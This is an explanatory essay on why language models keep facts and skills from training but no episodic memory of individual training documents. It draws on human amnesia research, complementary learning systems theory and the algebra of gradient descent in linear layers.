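# Why language models keep facts and skills but not memories of their training

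## Kinds of memory and how a language model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It gains its abilities through training, in which developers run the program over a vast body of text and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. A trained model can name Canberra as the capital of Australia and solve 3x + 5 = 20, but it cannot normally consult a record of the page that supplied the fact or the exercise that helped it learn the algebra. If a user asks where the fact about Canberra came from, the model may suggest an encyclopaedia or a geography textbook. This is a sensible guess based on where such facts appear, and the model could make the same guess whichever page it had learned the fact from.

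Psychologists distinguish semantic memory, which is general knowledge of facts and meanings, from procedural memory, which is knowing how to do something, and episodic memory, which is memory of a particular event at a certain time and place. Language models keep the first two kinds from their training but not the third. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) applies these categories to machine learning and finds that people value language models largely for their semantic memory. The terms can suggest too close an analogy with human memory, and *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms for language models, treats them as design vocabulary, not as evidence that a model's memory works like a person's.

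### Facts, skills and events

The psychologist Endel Tulving proposed the split between semantic and episodic memory in 1972, prompted by a conference in Pittsburgh the year before at which three papers on language understanding used the new phrase "semantic memory". In 1987, he recalled thinking that the speakers meant something other than the kind of memory that psychologists had studied since the 1880s, and that this older kind needed a name. He originally defined episodic memory as a system that receives and stores information about dated events and how they relate to one another in time and space.

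Tulving later made his definition of episodic memory much stricter. In 1983 he argued that episodic and semantic memory were separate systems in the brain, and he made the feeling of recollection central to episodic memory. His *Origin of Autonoesis in Episodic Memory* explains that by 1999 the definition required "mental time travel", in which a person re-experiences a past event and is aware of having lived through it. Renoult and Rugg (2020), in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, find that he considered the two systems interdependent from 1972 onward.

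Procedural memory entered the scheme through the study of amnesia. It covers skills that people learn gradually and can barely describe. Solving an equation fits only partly, since Tulving's semantic memory already included rules and algorithms for manipulating symbols. A model that solves for x may be using something like a stated rule, something like a practised routine, or both. The distinction matters little for explaining why models don't remember training episodes, because neither the rule nor the routine includes the occasion on which it was learned.

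### Patients who kept one kind and lost another

In 1953 a surgeon tried to control H.M.'s epilepsy by removing tissue from both of his medial temporal lobes, which lie deep in the brain and include the hippocampus. Afterwards H.M. forgot daily events almost as fast as they happened. *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* (Squire, 2009) describes how the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He learned the skill over ten trials and kept it across three days, but at the end of testing he did not remember having done the task before.

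H.M. is good but imperfect evidence that skills can survive without memories of practice. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that experimenters gave him verbal instructions every time, so he was using factual knowledge along with whatever motor skill he had learned. His case is also a poor guide to how learning facts differs from forming memories of events, because the surgery impaired both.

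K.C. is the better case for that. He suffered brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, at the age of 30, and lost every memory of events in his own life, including those from before the accident. He still knew that his parents owned a summer cottage and that he had spent a lot of time there, and he could find it on a map, but he could not recall a single visit. When Tulving described dramatic events from his past to him in full, K.C. neither remembered them nor found them familiar, just as with invented events.

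Tulving (2002), in *Episodic Memory*, concedes it is logically possible that K.C. kept facts rather than events because people rehearse facts more often, and describes two experiments that bear on this. His group taught K.C. 64 three-word sentences, such as "reporter sent review", and 96 joke definitions, such as "performs a daily massage: toothbrush". K.C. learned slowly but retained a substantial portion over weeks and months. He could not recollect any of his visits to the laboratory, although each visit had lasted hours and each item took only seconds. Other researchers, including Larry Squire, suspect that such slow learning in amnesic patients relies on a small remnant of episodic memory that tests fail to detect. That dispute is about how completely the kinds of memory separate in the brain, and it does not change the observation that a person can learn a fact and have no usable memory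 of the lesson. This pattern helped motivate the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the brain records events quickly in one place and builds general knowledge slowly in another.

### Source, familiarity and recollection

Source memory is memory for where a piece of information came from. Healthy people often lose it, but usually less completely than amnesic patients do. In *Retrieval without Recollection*, Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984) had two experimenters read out made-up facts, such as that Bob Hope's father was a fireman, which subjects could have learned only from them. Eight patients with severe memory disorders were tested on the facts within seconds or minutes. For nearly 40% of their correct answers, they failed to recollect that either experimenter had told them the fact. Healthy subjects, tested when their recall of the facts had dropped to a similar level,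 often mixed up the two experimenters but rarely forgot that one of them was the source. Schacter and colleagues call mixing up the experimenters source forgetting, and forgetting that either one was the source source amnesia.

*Slowly learned but not forgotten* (Pauly‐Takacs and Moulin, 2025) describes source amnesia in CJ, a teenager with amnesia following brain tumours. A researcher taught him and his younger sister twelve abbreviations. Five years later, CJ recalled nine and his sister three. His sister knew she had learned them from the researcher, and said "I know we did these" even of some she could no longer expand. CJ gave other origins. For example, he said he had learned NCP, for National Car Parks, from visiting the car park and had known it for nine years. The study had only one patient and one control, and CJ may have come across some of the abbreviations elsewhere in the meantime.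 But someone who did not know about the lessons would have had no reason to doubt his explanations.

Normal source memory also involves plausible guessing. *Monitoring what is real* summarises the source monitoring framework, an influential account in which human memories have no labels that state their origin. People infer the origin from features of the memory. If they remember a news story with sounds but no pictures, for example, it was probably on the radio. They also use general knowledge. In an example from *Source memory for advertisements*, people decide that they must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the newspaper's politics, which requires no memory of reading it. It would therefore be unfair to demand a literal label from a language model, but a correct answer about a source is weak evidence of memory when the content alone reveals the source.

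Recognition can also succeed with very little detail. In George Mandler's example, quoted in *Clinical recognition memory testing in older adults should move beyond accuracy alone*, you see a man on a bus and are sure you have met him, then work out that he is the butcher from the supermarket. The first feeling is familiarity. Recollection is recovering details about a particular encounter, such as when or where it took place. Yonelinas, Ramey and Riddell (2022) argue in *Recognition Memory* that the two are distinct processes, because some experimental manipulations affect only one of them. The rival view is that recollection is just a stronger version of the signal behind familiarity.

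Two of their points apply to machines whichever view is right. The first is that knowing the animal in front of you is a dog differs from knowing that you have met this dog before. Similarly, a model may predict a passage easily because it is ordinary English or because that passage was in its training data. The second is that the share of studied items someone recognizes does not measure memory by itself. Yonelinas and colleagues imagine one group that calls 78% of previously studied pictures "old" and another that calls 60% of them old. The first group also calls 35% of new pictures old, against 10% for the second, so these figures alone don't show which group has the better memory. Likewise, a model that answered "yes, I have seen this" to everything would score perfectly if tested only on its training data.

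### How training works

Before training, software cuts text into tokens, short strings from a fixed list that includes many common words and fragments of rarer ones. A model takes in a sequence of tokens and calculates the probability that each token on the list comes next. The numbers it uses in this calculation are called weights, or parameters. The model uses the same set of weights for geography, algebra and everything else.

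The training text itself supplies the correct answers, since the next token is already on the page. Suppose a document contains "The capital of Australia is Canberra", that "Canberra" is a single token, and that the half-trained model gives it a probability of 0.20. Developers work with the logarithm of this number, the log-probability, which here is about −1.61. A perfect prediction has a log-probability of 0 and poorer ones are further below it. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the log-probability of a whole passage is the sum of those of its tokens. Averaging over the T tokens of the passage and flipping the sign gives the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

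loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

In each update, the software runs a batch of passages through the model and computes the loss. For each weight, it uses calculus to find the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The full set of these rates is the gradient. The software then moves every weight a small step in the direction that should lower the loss. In the example, the probability of "Canberra" might rise from 0.20 to 0.21, which lowers the loss on that token from 1.61 to 1.56. The software then moves on to the next batch and repeats this process, called gradient descent, an enormous number of times.

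A training episode is one occasion on which a text is used in such an update. It leaves behind only a change to the weights, which combines the text's influence with that of every other passage in the batch. Later updates change the same weights again. The loss favours anything that makes the next token easier to predict, which can include the peculiarities of one document. It has no separate term for keeping a document's address or the date of the update. Developers could include these details in the training text, and the model would then learn to predict them like any other tokens.

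Pretraining is the first and longest stage, and now uses trillions of tokens of text. Fine-tuning comes later and is smaller. Developers may continue next-token training on examples of good answers, or use a reward in place of the fixed text, for instance by making outputs that reach the correct solution to a problem more likely. Both methods usually adjust the weights that pretraining produced rather than adding a separate store.

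In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, while the context changes. The context is the text the model is processing, including the user's question and the conversation so far. If someone pastes in an article, the model can quote it and work out whether one paragraph came before another. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports that when models judge the order of events within their context, the distance between the events affects them as it does people. Once the article leaves the context, the model can no longer quote it or work out the order of its paragraphs. In a loosely similar way, H.M. could hold a three-digit number for fifteen minutes by rehearsing it, but forgot the whole event when his attention moved elsewhere. Products that seem to remember earlier conversations often rely on retrieval, in which software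 saves text outside the model and puts it back into the context when it seems relevant.

### A test for a retained training episode

"The model remembers its training" could mean almost anything between knowing a fact and reliving an afternoon. A usable standard needs to be narrower. A model has retained a training episode, in the sense that matters here, if what it retains meets four conditions:

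1. It preserves the content of one encounter, including details that general knowledge of the subject would not supply.
2. It keeps that encounter apart from similar ones.
3. It carries the encounter's source or time.
4. The model can reach it from a cue and use it in an answer.

If the training data included a blog post that taught 3x + 5 = 20 with three melons and a five-dollar bag, a model would meet none of the conditions just by solving the equation. To meet the first, it would have to reproduce the melons and the bag. It would fail the second if it combined the bag with lemons from another post. To meet the third, it would have to identify the blog, or roughly when in training the post appeared, more reliably than by guessing. Testing this requires documents with unlikely sources as well as obvious ones. The fourth condition rules out traces that only an outsider can find. A researcher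 with access to the weights might detect that the post was in training, even though no question about melons gets the model to use that trace.

The evidence on language models has to be judged separately for each condition, because a result can be strong evidence for one and irrelevant to another. A model that recites a paragraph word for word has preserved its content but may have no information about where the paragraph came from. If a model can tell texts it trained on from new ones, it may have something closer to familiarity than to recollection.

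The test does not require conscious experience. It is close to Tulving's 1972 definition, which concerned stored information about dated events, and omits the re-experiencing that he later made essential. Animal researchers made a similar choice when they adopted the term "episodic-like memory", for example for jays that hide food and later recover it. *Neuroscientist’s Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* reviews tasks that test for such memory, several of which check whether an animal has linked what happened with where and when it happened. A model that met all four conditions would have a record of its training that it could consult, but whether it would have any conscious experience while doing so is a separate question.

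## Memory research on why one network struggles to keep both events and general knowledge

A healthy person can often meet these four conditions after living through an event once. Psychologists who modelled memory on computers in the 1980s found this surprisingly hard to reproduce. Their models were neural networks, in which simple units pass signals along weighted connections and training adjusts the weights. Language models are very large networks of the same general kind. The small networks of the 1980s learned general patterns well, but they could lose almost everything they had learned as soon as training moved on to new material.

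### The network that lost its addition facts

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1. Once it had learned them, they switched to the 17 sums that include a two. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that within five rounds of practice on the twos, the network's accuracy on the ones sums fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference.

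People forget too, but more slowly. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had subjects learn pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" and "regal", and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. After fully learning the second list, the subjects could still recall more than half of the first. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, with an extra input that served as something like a source label by indicating which list each question was about. Despite this label, the network lost virtually the whole first list before it got anything on the second list right.

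These tests counted an item as forgotten if the network failed to produce the right answer, which can overstate the loss. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old material, and often found that it relearned very quickly. The weights must have retained some information about the old items even when the network could no longer produce the right answers. Later work found that some forgetting involves more than a failure to produce the right answer.

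### Why overlap causes the damage

French traces the problem to overlap between representations, the patterns of activity that inputs produce across a network's units. If two inputs activate many of the same units, they rely on many of the same weights, so changing those weights for one input affects how the network responds to the other.

A made-up network with three weights shows the arithmetic. Each weight is 0.5, and the network's answer is the sum of the weights for whichever inputs are on. Item A turns on the first and second inputs, and the network correctly answers 1. Item B turns on the second and third inputs. The network answers 1 again, but here the right answer is 0. One step of gradient descent on B, with a learning rate of 0.5, lowers the second and third weights to 0. The network now gets B right, but its answer to A has dropped to 0.5, although nobody trained it on A. For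 a network this simple:

change in answer to A = learning rate × error on B × overlap

The error is the right answer minus the network's answer, which is −1 here. The overlap is the number of inputs that both items turn on, which is 1 here. If there were no overlap, training on B would not change the network's answer for A.

The same formula describes generalisation. If A and B were two birds and the question was whether they have feathers, training on B would improve the network's answer for A, but only if their representations overlapped. Researchers in the 1990s repeatedly ran into this trade-off between forgetting and generalisation. French's remedy, activation sharpening, boosted the most active units for each item and damped the rest, so that each item used only a few units. It significantly reduced forgetting if there were not too many items to learn, but networks with such sparse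 codes tended to generalise worse.

### A slow learner and a fast learner

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) took these failures as a clue to how the brain is organised. The neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, handles most perception, language and reasoning. If it eventually holds our long-term knowledge, it is puzzling that new memories depend on the hippocampus first and can take years to transfer to the neocortex.

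They argue that the brain has two learning systems because no single one can store both events and general knowledge well. The neocortex uses overlapping codes and changes its connections only slightly with each experience, so it gradually extracts what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus makes large changes to its connections at once. Its codes are sparse, meaning that few neurons are active at a time, and those neurons respond to particular combinations of features, so even similar events get fairly separate codes. A fragment of an event can then bring back the rest. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) gives the example of an animal that has met a lion at a watering hole and should avoid the place without needing a second encounter. Seeing the watering hole reactivates part of the stored pattern, and the strengthened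 connections reactivate the rest, including the lion.

The slow learner has to be slow for a statistical reason. Suppose one weight estimates how strongly two features go together, using the rule:

new weight = old weight + ε × (latest observation − old weight)

If the learning rate ε is 1, the weight copies the latest observation. If ε is 0.01, the weight is a running average in which each observation starts with a 1% share, which shrinks to about 0.4% after another hundred observations. The average is a much better guide to the world than any single observation, but nobody could work out the individual observations from it. McClelland and colleagues describe learning procedures of this kind as storing no examples, so that the adjustment to the weights is "the only residue of the example". Small steps also help gradient descent in a network with several layers, because the best change to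 one weight depends on the current values of the others.

They also explain how a fact can outlive the memory of learning it. Someone at a family reunion for a grandfather's 70th birthday watches live on television as Neil Armstrong steps onto the moon and speaks. The brain later reactivates the event many times. If the reactivations include the reunion, the neocortex can gradually learn that as well. If they happen in many different settings and leave the reunion out, only Armstrong's words become permanent knowledge. So a slow learner can in principle retain the time and place of an event, but only if it repeatedly receives them together with the content.

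### Teaching a network about penguins

McClelland and colleagues used a network designed by David Rumelhart. Given a concept and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", it had to turn on the right completions, in this case "grow", "move" and "fly". It learned about eight specific plants and animals, along with broader categories such as "bird" and "tree". The researchers trained it on the full set of facts 500 times. After 25 passes the network's internal codes were still close to random, with the code for the oak more similar to the canary's than to the pine's. By 200 passes it had separated plants from animals, and by 500 it had also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. This hierarchy emerged without being programmed in, because similar things required similar answers.

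The overlapping codes then helped the network generalize to a new bird. The researchers taught it what kind of thing a sparrow is, mixing this in with the old facts, and the network gave the sparrow a code close to those of the robin and the canary. It could then answer questions about what sparrows have and can do without any training on those questions. Where the robin and the canary differed, its answer was a compromise between the two.

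The researchers then taught the trained network about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly, in two ways with the same learning rate. In focused training, they presented only the penguin facts. In interleaved training, they added those facts to the full set and continued training on all of it. Focused training taught the network about penguins much faster, but it also shifted the network's answers about other animals, and to a lesser extent plants, towards swimming and not flying. This slightly improved the answers for fish, which do swim and don't fly, but made those for other birds much worse. Interleaved training took longer, but the network eventually learned about the penguin with barely any damage to its other answers. Whenever a penguin update pushed the shared weights too far, the next robin or canary example pushed them back, until the network settled on a representation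 of penguins that fitted among the others.

French describes a possible parallel in animals. Rats learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 seconds again. Their earlier training on the 40-second interval did not help them relearn it, which suggests that the 8-second training had overwritten it. Other rats that learned the two intervals mixed together could later switch between them quickly.

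### Replay, and learning that turned out to be fast

Animals cannot control the order in which their experiences repeat. McClelland and colleagues proposed that the hippocampus reactivates stored events during rest and sleep, so that the neocortex learns from them a little at a time, interleaved with other experiences. Recordings from rats support this. Kumaran and colleagues review studies in which cells that fire at particular places in a maze fire again in the same order while the animal is inactive, about 20 times faster than during the original run. Disrupting the bursts of activity that carry these replays impairs the rats' later memory. Replay differs from the original experience because it favours places where the animal found a reward and can join pieces of different routes into a shortcut that the rat never took.

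A study on rats also forced a revision of the theory. The rats took several weeks to learn six pairings of a flavour with a location in an arena, then learned two new pairings from one exposure each. They needed the hippocampus to learn the new pairings, but the memories survived its removal only two days later. In an unfamiliar arena the rats learned no faster than before. The network from the 1995 paper showed a similar pattern in simulations. It quickly learned about a new bird that could fly, but needed slow, interleaved training to learn about one that swam instead. Kumaran and colleagues therefore dropped the claim that the neocortex always learns slowly. How fast it learns depends on how well new information fits existing knowledge.

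This revision makes it less surprising that a network with extensive prior knowledge can learn facts rapidly. It does not extend easily to memory of episodes, because prior knowledge usually does not supply the details that make an episode distinctive, such as its date or an oddity in the wording.

### Disputes about what the slow learner ends up with

In the standard account of consolidation, memories of both events and facts eventually stop depending on the hippocampus. Nadel and Moscovitch (1997), in *Memory consolidation, retrograde amnesia and the hippocampal complex*, argue that amnesic patients do not fit this account. Patients with extensive damage often lose personal events from the past 25 to 40 years, with no sign that older events are better preserved, but they tend to lose fewer facts and to keep the older ones. Nadel and Moscovitch add that if consolidation took that long, most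 people in history would have died before consolidating any memories of their own lives. Defenders of the standard account treat such cases as exceptions, and patients with less damage do sometimes keep their old memories.

Nadel and Moscovitch proposed an alternative, multiple trace theory. As *The medial temporal lobe* summarises it, each reactivation of an event's memory leaves another context-rich trace in the hippocampus, while the traces in the neocortex are largely context-free. Brain imaging provides some support. *Memory consolidation from a reinforcement learning perspective* cites studies that found hippocampal activity when people recollected vivid events from any period of their lives, although activity alone does not show that the hippocampus was necessary. Moscovitch and Gilboa, in *Systems consolidation, transformation and reorganization*, conclude that the hippocampus keeps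 its role in representing episodes, however old they are.

The two accounts differ on what a machine with only a slow learner could remember. If McClelland and colleagues are right, enough repetition could build an episode into it, including the time and place. Multiple trace theory suggests that detailed memory for events always needs a fast learner as well. Neither account gives reason to expect a slow learner to keep a record of most things it met only once or twice.

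Even with both systems intact, people partly reconstruct what they remember. *Autobiographical Memory Retrieval and Hippocampal Activation as a Function of Repetition* describes how Frederic Bartlett had people retell a story, "The War of the Ghosts", repeatedly. Their versions varied considerably and typically became shorter and more stereotyped. A language model should therefore not fail a test of episodic memory just because it fills some gaps with general knowledge, as long as other details come from the encounter.

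A more recent theory concerns which memories the neocortex should learn from. In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) built a model in which a "teacher" network generates examples, a "notebook" stores them and a "student" learns from the notebook's replays. When the teacher was perfectly predictable, more replay kept improving the student's predictions for new cases, and the student could eventually recall every stored example. When the examples contained noise, replay improved predictions for new cases at first but then made them worse, while the student kept getting better at reproducing the old examples, including their noise. Sun and colleagues propose that the brain avoids this by consolidating a memory only as far as it helps generalisation.

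Sun and colleagues give the example of a girl who spends a day at a lake with her father. The fact that birds can catch fish is worth consolidating, but the detail that her father's shirt was the same colour as the strawberries stays in the hippocampus as part of her memory of the day. Even an arbitrary fact, such as the name "Paris" for the capital of France, can be worth consolidating, because the link always holds and learning it improves future predictions. The theory matches the division between facts and episodes well. However, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to measure the predictability of a real experience, so the theory's fit with past studies of amnesia depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

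### How far this applies to language models

Before today's language models existed, Kumaran and colleagues compared deep networks, those with many layers, to the slow learner in the neocortex. Both learn gradually from large numbers of interleaved examples. Pretraining fits this description. Developers shuffle the documents, so one batch may contain a page on Australian cities, an algebra exercise and a film review, and no subject dominates the updates for long. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of texts is more like the focused penguin training and can also cause interference in current models.

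A standard language model has no equivalent of the hippocampus once training is over. It normally has no access to its training data, and its context is only temporary. During training, the closest equivalent is the dataset on the developers' computers, which keeps every document separate. Software feeds these documents to the network in mixed order. A closer parallel is the Deep Q-Network, cited by Kumaran and colleagues, a program that learned to play Atari games partly by saving its experiences and training on them again later.

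Language models differ from the brain in the route that information takes. According to the theory, the hippocampus stores events first and then replays some of them to the neocortex, often those that were rewarding or surprising. In pretraining, each document changes the weights directly. Its influence depends heavily on how often the same material appears in the data, and no separate system has to select which details to keep.

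A slow learner can still memorise. McClelland and colleagues noted that even completely arbitrary material could enter the neocortex if the brain reactivated it often enough, and Sun and colleagues' student memorised noisy examples when replay continued without limit. Language models can therefore reproduce some heavily repeated passages word for word without contradicting the theory. But like Armstrong's words, a speech that appears on hundreds of websites comes up in so many settings that it isn't linked to any one of them.

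The early experiments probably also exaggerate how easily a large model forgets. French cites McRae and Hetherington, who found that catastrophic interference disappeared when they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly structured domain. New items then resembled what the network already knew and needed no drastic changes to the weights. Language is highly structured, and a pretrained model has seen an enormous sample of it. The argument from overlap also does not prove that one set of weights cannot hold separate records of events. A network with billions of weights might have room to give a distinctive document a fairly separate code while using overlapping codes for everything else, but experiments on networks with a few dozen units cannot show whether this happens.

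Sun and colleagues' results may explain why developers could get so far without a fast store. They compared a student that had a notebook with one that saw each example only once. The notebook helped most when the number of stored examples was about equal to the number of weights in the student. When fresh examples were plentiful, the student learned to generalise just as well without it. Their student learned a much simpler rule than anything in language, so applying this result to models trained on trillions of tokens is speculative. If it does apply, a model with abundant data doesn't need to store individual experiences to learn general knowledge, and the remaining reason to build a fast store is to remember the experiences themselves.

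## What gradient descent leaves in the weights

In the networks that McClelland and colleagues described, an example leaves only a small adjustment to the weights. For a linear layer, the simplest part of a network, a few lines of algebra show the exact form of that adjustment and what someone would need, besides the finished weights, to recover the example. Large language models contain many linear layers with other operations in between, so this result needs some changes before it applies to a whole model.

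### One layer, one example at a time

A linear layer takes in a list of numbers x and multiplies it by a grid of weights W to produce an output list y. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

yᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ

Raising the weight Wᵢⱼ slightly raises yᵢ by that amount times xⱼ and leaves the other outputs alone. The loss L therefore changes with that weight at the rate ∂L/∂yᵢ × xⱼ. Gradient descent moves the weight the opposite way, scaled by a learning rate η:

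change in Wᵢⱼ = eᵢ xⱼ, where eᵢ = −η ∂L/∂yᵢ

The list e is the error signal. It has one number for each output, which gives the direction and strength of the push that training applies to that output. Multiplying every entry of e by every entry of x fills a whole grid, called an outer product and written e xᵀ. The raised T, for "transposed", turns the column x into a row. Each training example adds one such grid to the weights, so after many examples:

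W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜ xₜᵀ

Here W₀ stands for the weights before training. Multiplying both sides by a new input x gives the layer's output for that input:

Wx = W₀x + Σₜ eₜ (xₜ · x)

The term xₜ · x is a dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. For inputs of similar size, it is large when they are alike and zero when they are at right angles (orthogonal). So the layer's output is its untrained output plus every past error signal, each weighted by how closely its input matches the present one. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, call this the dual form of the layer. It has the structure of a key-value memory, with past inputs as keys and error signals as values. They say the mathematics isn't new and trace it to 1964 work on the perceptron, an early neural network.

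### Three episodes in two numbers

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, starts with both weights at zero and goes through three training episodes. The first two episodes might come from similar pages about Australian cities, and the third from a film review. The example uses assumed error signals to keep the arithmetic short.

| Episode | Input | Error signal | Change to the weights | Match with (1, 0) | Contribution to the answer |
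|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.5 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −0.5 | (0, −0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | (1.4, −0.2) | | 1.4 |

The finished layer consists of two weights, 1.4 and −0.2. If it receives the first input again, it returns 1.4, of which 1.0 comes from the first episode and 0.4 from the second, but the split can't be recovered from the output. The training history can't be recovered from the weights either, because a layer trained only once, on the input (1.4, −0.2) with an error signal of 1, would have the same weights and respond identically to every input.

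A bigger layer would not solve this problem. For any two episodes, whatever the size of the layer:

e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ = ½(e₁ + e₂)(x₁ + x₂)ᵀ + ½(e₁ − e₂)(x₁ − x₂)ᵀ

The right-hand side describes two episodes with blended inputs and errors that never happened but would have left exactly the same weights. Someone who knew what real inputs look like could rule out some of these false histories, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the layer.

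### What the sum leaves out

The sum has no equivalent of the slot, index entry, date and full text that a database would keep for each training document. All the episodes change the same weights, so none has its own slot. An input draws on past episodes only through similarity, and it draws on all the similar ones at once. The subscript t labels the episodes in the formula, but nothing in W corresponds to it.

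The text is missing because the values in this memory are error signals. In a language model's last layer, the error signal for each possible next token is proportional to 1 minus the model's probability for the token that came next, and to 0 minus the model's probability for every other token. If the next token is "Canberra" and the model gave it a probability of 0.20, training pushes its score up with a strength of 0.80. If the probability was 0.99, the strength is 0.01. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a layer trained this way as a memory of how surprising each input was. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) similarly concludes that linear layers "memorize their experienced error patterns".

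How much a page changes the weights therefore depends on what the model could already predict. The first few pages to mention Canberra might change them a lot, while the five-hundredth changes them very little, even if it has the same wording. This suits learning facts, because training stops adjusting the weights for a fact once the model predicts it well. A record of events, however, would need a separate trace of the five-hundredth page.

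The keys are also numbers rather than text. Each layer after the first receives numbers that earlier layers computed from the current token and the tokens before it. Those numbers can encode the page's source only if the text has already stated it.

A model can still recall a passage word for word if the passage produces patterns unlike those of any other text and training has gone over it many times. When the passage's opening words appear in the context, the matching error signals from training raise the score of the word that came next. Adding that word to the context recreates the next pattern, which raises the score of the following word, and the process repeats. The model can then recite the passage even though its weights contain no readable copy of it. How many passages a model could hold this way depends on its storage capacity, which researchers measure in bits.

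### Order, momentum and weight decay

The order of training affects the final weights because each error depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. Reordering the examples therefore changes the terms of the sum, not just their order. Suppose the layer should output 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and that the error signal is the correct output minus the layer's output. If (1, 0) comes first, its error is 1 and the weights become (1, 0). The layer then outputs 0.8 for the second input, so the error is 0.2 and the weights end at (1.16, 0.12). In the opposite order, they end at (1.0, 0.6).

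So timing affects the weights, but the effect carries much less information than a date would. To work out the order from (1.0, 0.6), someone would need to know both inputs and both right answers. Irie and colleagues looked for effects of timing in a small image classifier by checking when its best-matching training examples had occurred. These were spread noisily over the whole run, with no clear sign that recent examples mattered more.

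Developers also rarely use plain gradient descent. Many add momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next. With a typical setting of 0.9, an error signal pushes the weights at full strength once, then at 90%, then 81%, and falls below 10% 22 steps after the first push. Each update therefore blends the current batch with the ones just before it. The weights are still a sum of outer products, with slightly different coefficients. Adam, another common method, also divides the change to each weight by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Because the divisor differs from weight to weight, an update is no longer a simple outer product.

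Weight decay makes a bigger difference to old episodes. At each step it shrinks every weight by a small fraction, usually the learning rate η times a decay setting λ, which shrinks the contributions of all earlier updates too. Wang and Aitchison, in *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (2024), showed that the weights in AdamW, a widely used version of Adam with weight decay, are a moving average of past updates. If the learning rate is constant, an update's share fades with the number of steps since it was made:

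share of an old update ∝ e^(−steps since / τ), where τ = 1/(ηλ)

This is much like the running average McClelland and colleagues used to explain slow learning, except that it averages whole updates instead of single observations. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) measured which value of τ gives the best language models. With one training token per weight, the best τ was about as long as the whole training run. With 1,000 tokens per weight, it was about 1% of the run. Their fitted rule gives roughly 10% at 100 tokens per weight. With τ at 10% of the run and a constant learning rate, an update made halfway through would contribute e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, as much to the final weights as the last update.

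Bergsma and colleagues note that each update depends on the weights at the time, whereas the moving average treats updates as fixed. Taken literally, the average would suggest that a model forgets most of what it learned in the first half of training, including facts. The dependence on current weights protects facts. If decay weakens the association between Australia and Canberra, the model predicts the next mention less well, so the error signal grows and the update strengthens the association again. An event that one document described once gets no such repair, unless other training data happens to involve the same details.

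An early update can also lose its effect without shrinking, because later training changes the rest of the network. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, had to include this effect to predict how well finished models would do on batches from different points in training. The pattern of performance across those batches hardly changed when they made large changes to the momentum settings, or even switched momentum off, which suggests that weight decay matters far more than momentum.

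### "Nothing is forgotten"

The dual form can also support the opposite conclusion, that a network keeps everything. Irie and colleagues remark that nothing is forgotten in a system written this way, since the list of keys and values contains the whole training history. On their account, only retrieval limits what the system can remember. Gershman and colleagues repeat the claim and relate it to evidence that people often fail to retrieve memories that are still stored.

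Irie and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then trained it on pictures of clothing. Its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. They used the dual form to trace one error, in which the network read a clear "1" as a "3". The image matched earlier examples of the digit 1, but in the last layer it matched pictures of dresses even more strongly, and dresses shared an output with the digit 3. The digit examples were still in the sum, but the clothing examples outweighed them. Without the clothing terms, the network's accuracy on digits would return to 97%.

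This is correct as algebra. With plain gradient descent and no weight decay, no term leaves the sum, so forgetting is interference from other terms. But ignoring the clothing terms requires knowing what they are. In the small example, we could remove the third episode by adding (0, 0.5) back to the weights, but only the table of episodes gives that figure. The two forms of the layer always give the same outputs, but the form that keeps only the weights doesn't include the list of episodes.

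Irie and colleagues had the list because they recorded every layer's inputs during training. For the digits alone, they recorded over 900 million numbers from 384,000 examples, while the network itself had about 1.3 million weights. They acknowledge that their method cannot be applied to a model that has already finished training. A released language model comes with its weights but no record of its layers' inputs during training. Even its developers would normally have no such record, though they would usually have kept the training documents.

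Even with the full list, the retrieval is unlike remembering an event. For a picture of a 6, some of the strongest single matches were pictures of 0, but the network still answered correctly because its many weaker matches with other 6s added up to more. In the last layer, the digit with the largest total match was the network's answer for about 85% of the images it classified correctly. Irie and colleagues also trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and gave it a passage about a warship that began "Her principal". The best matches were similar phrases about the guns and sails of three other ships, and did not include a similar sentence about the singer Nina Simone. The prediction drew on what many passages had in common, which can show how articles about warships are written but is no help in recalling a particular one.

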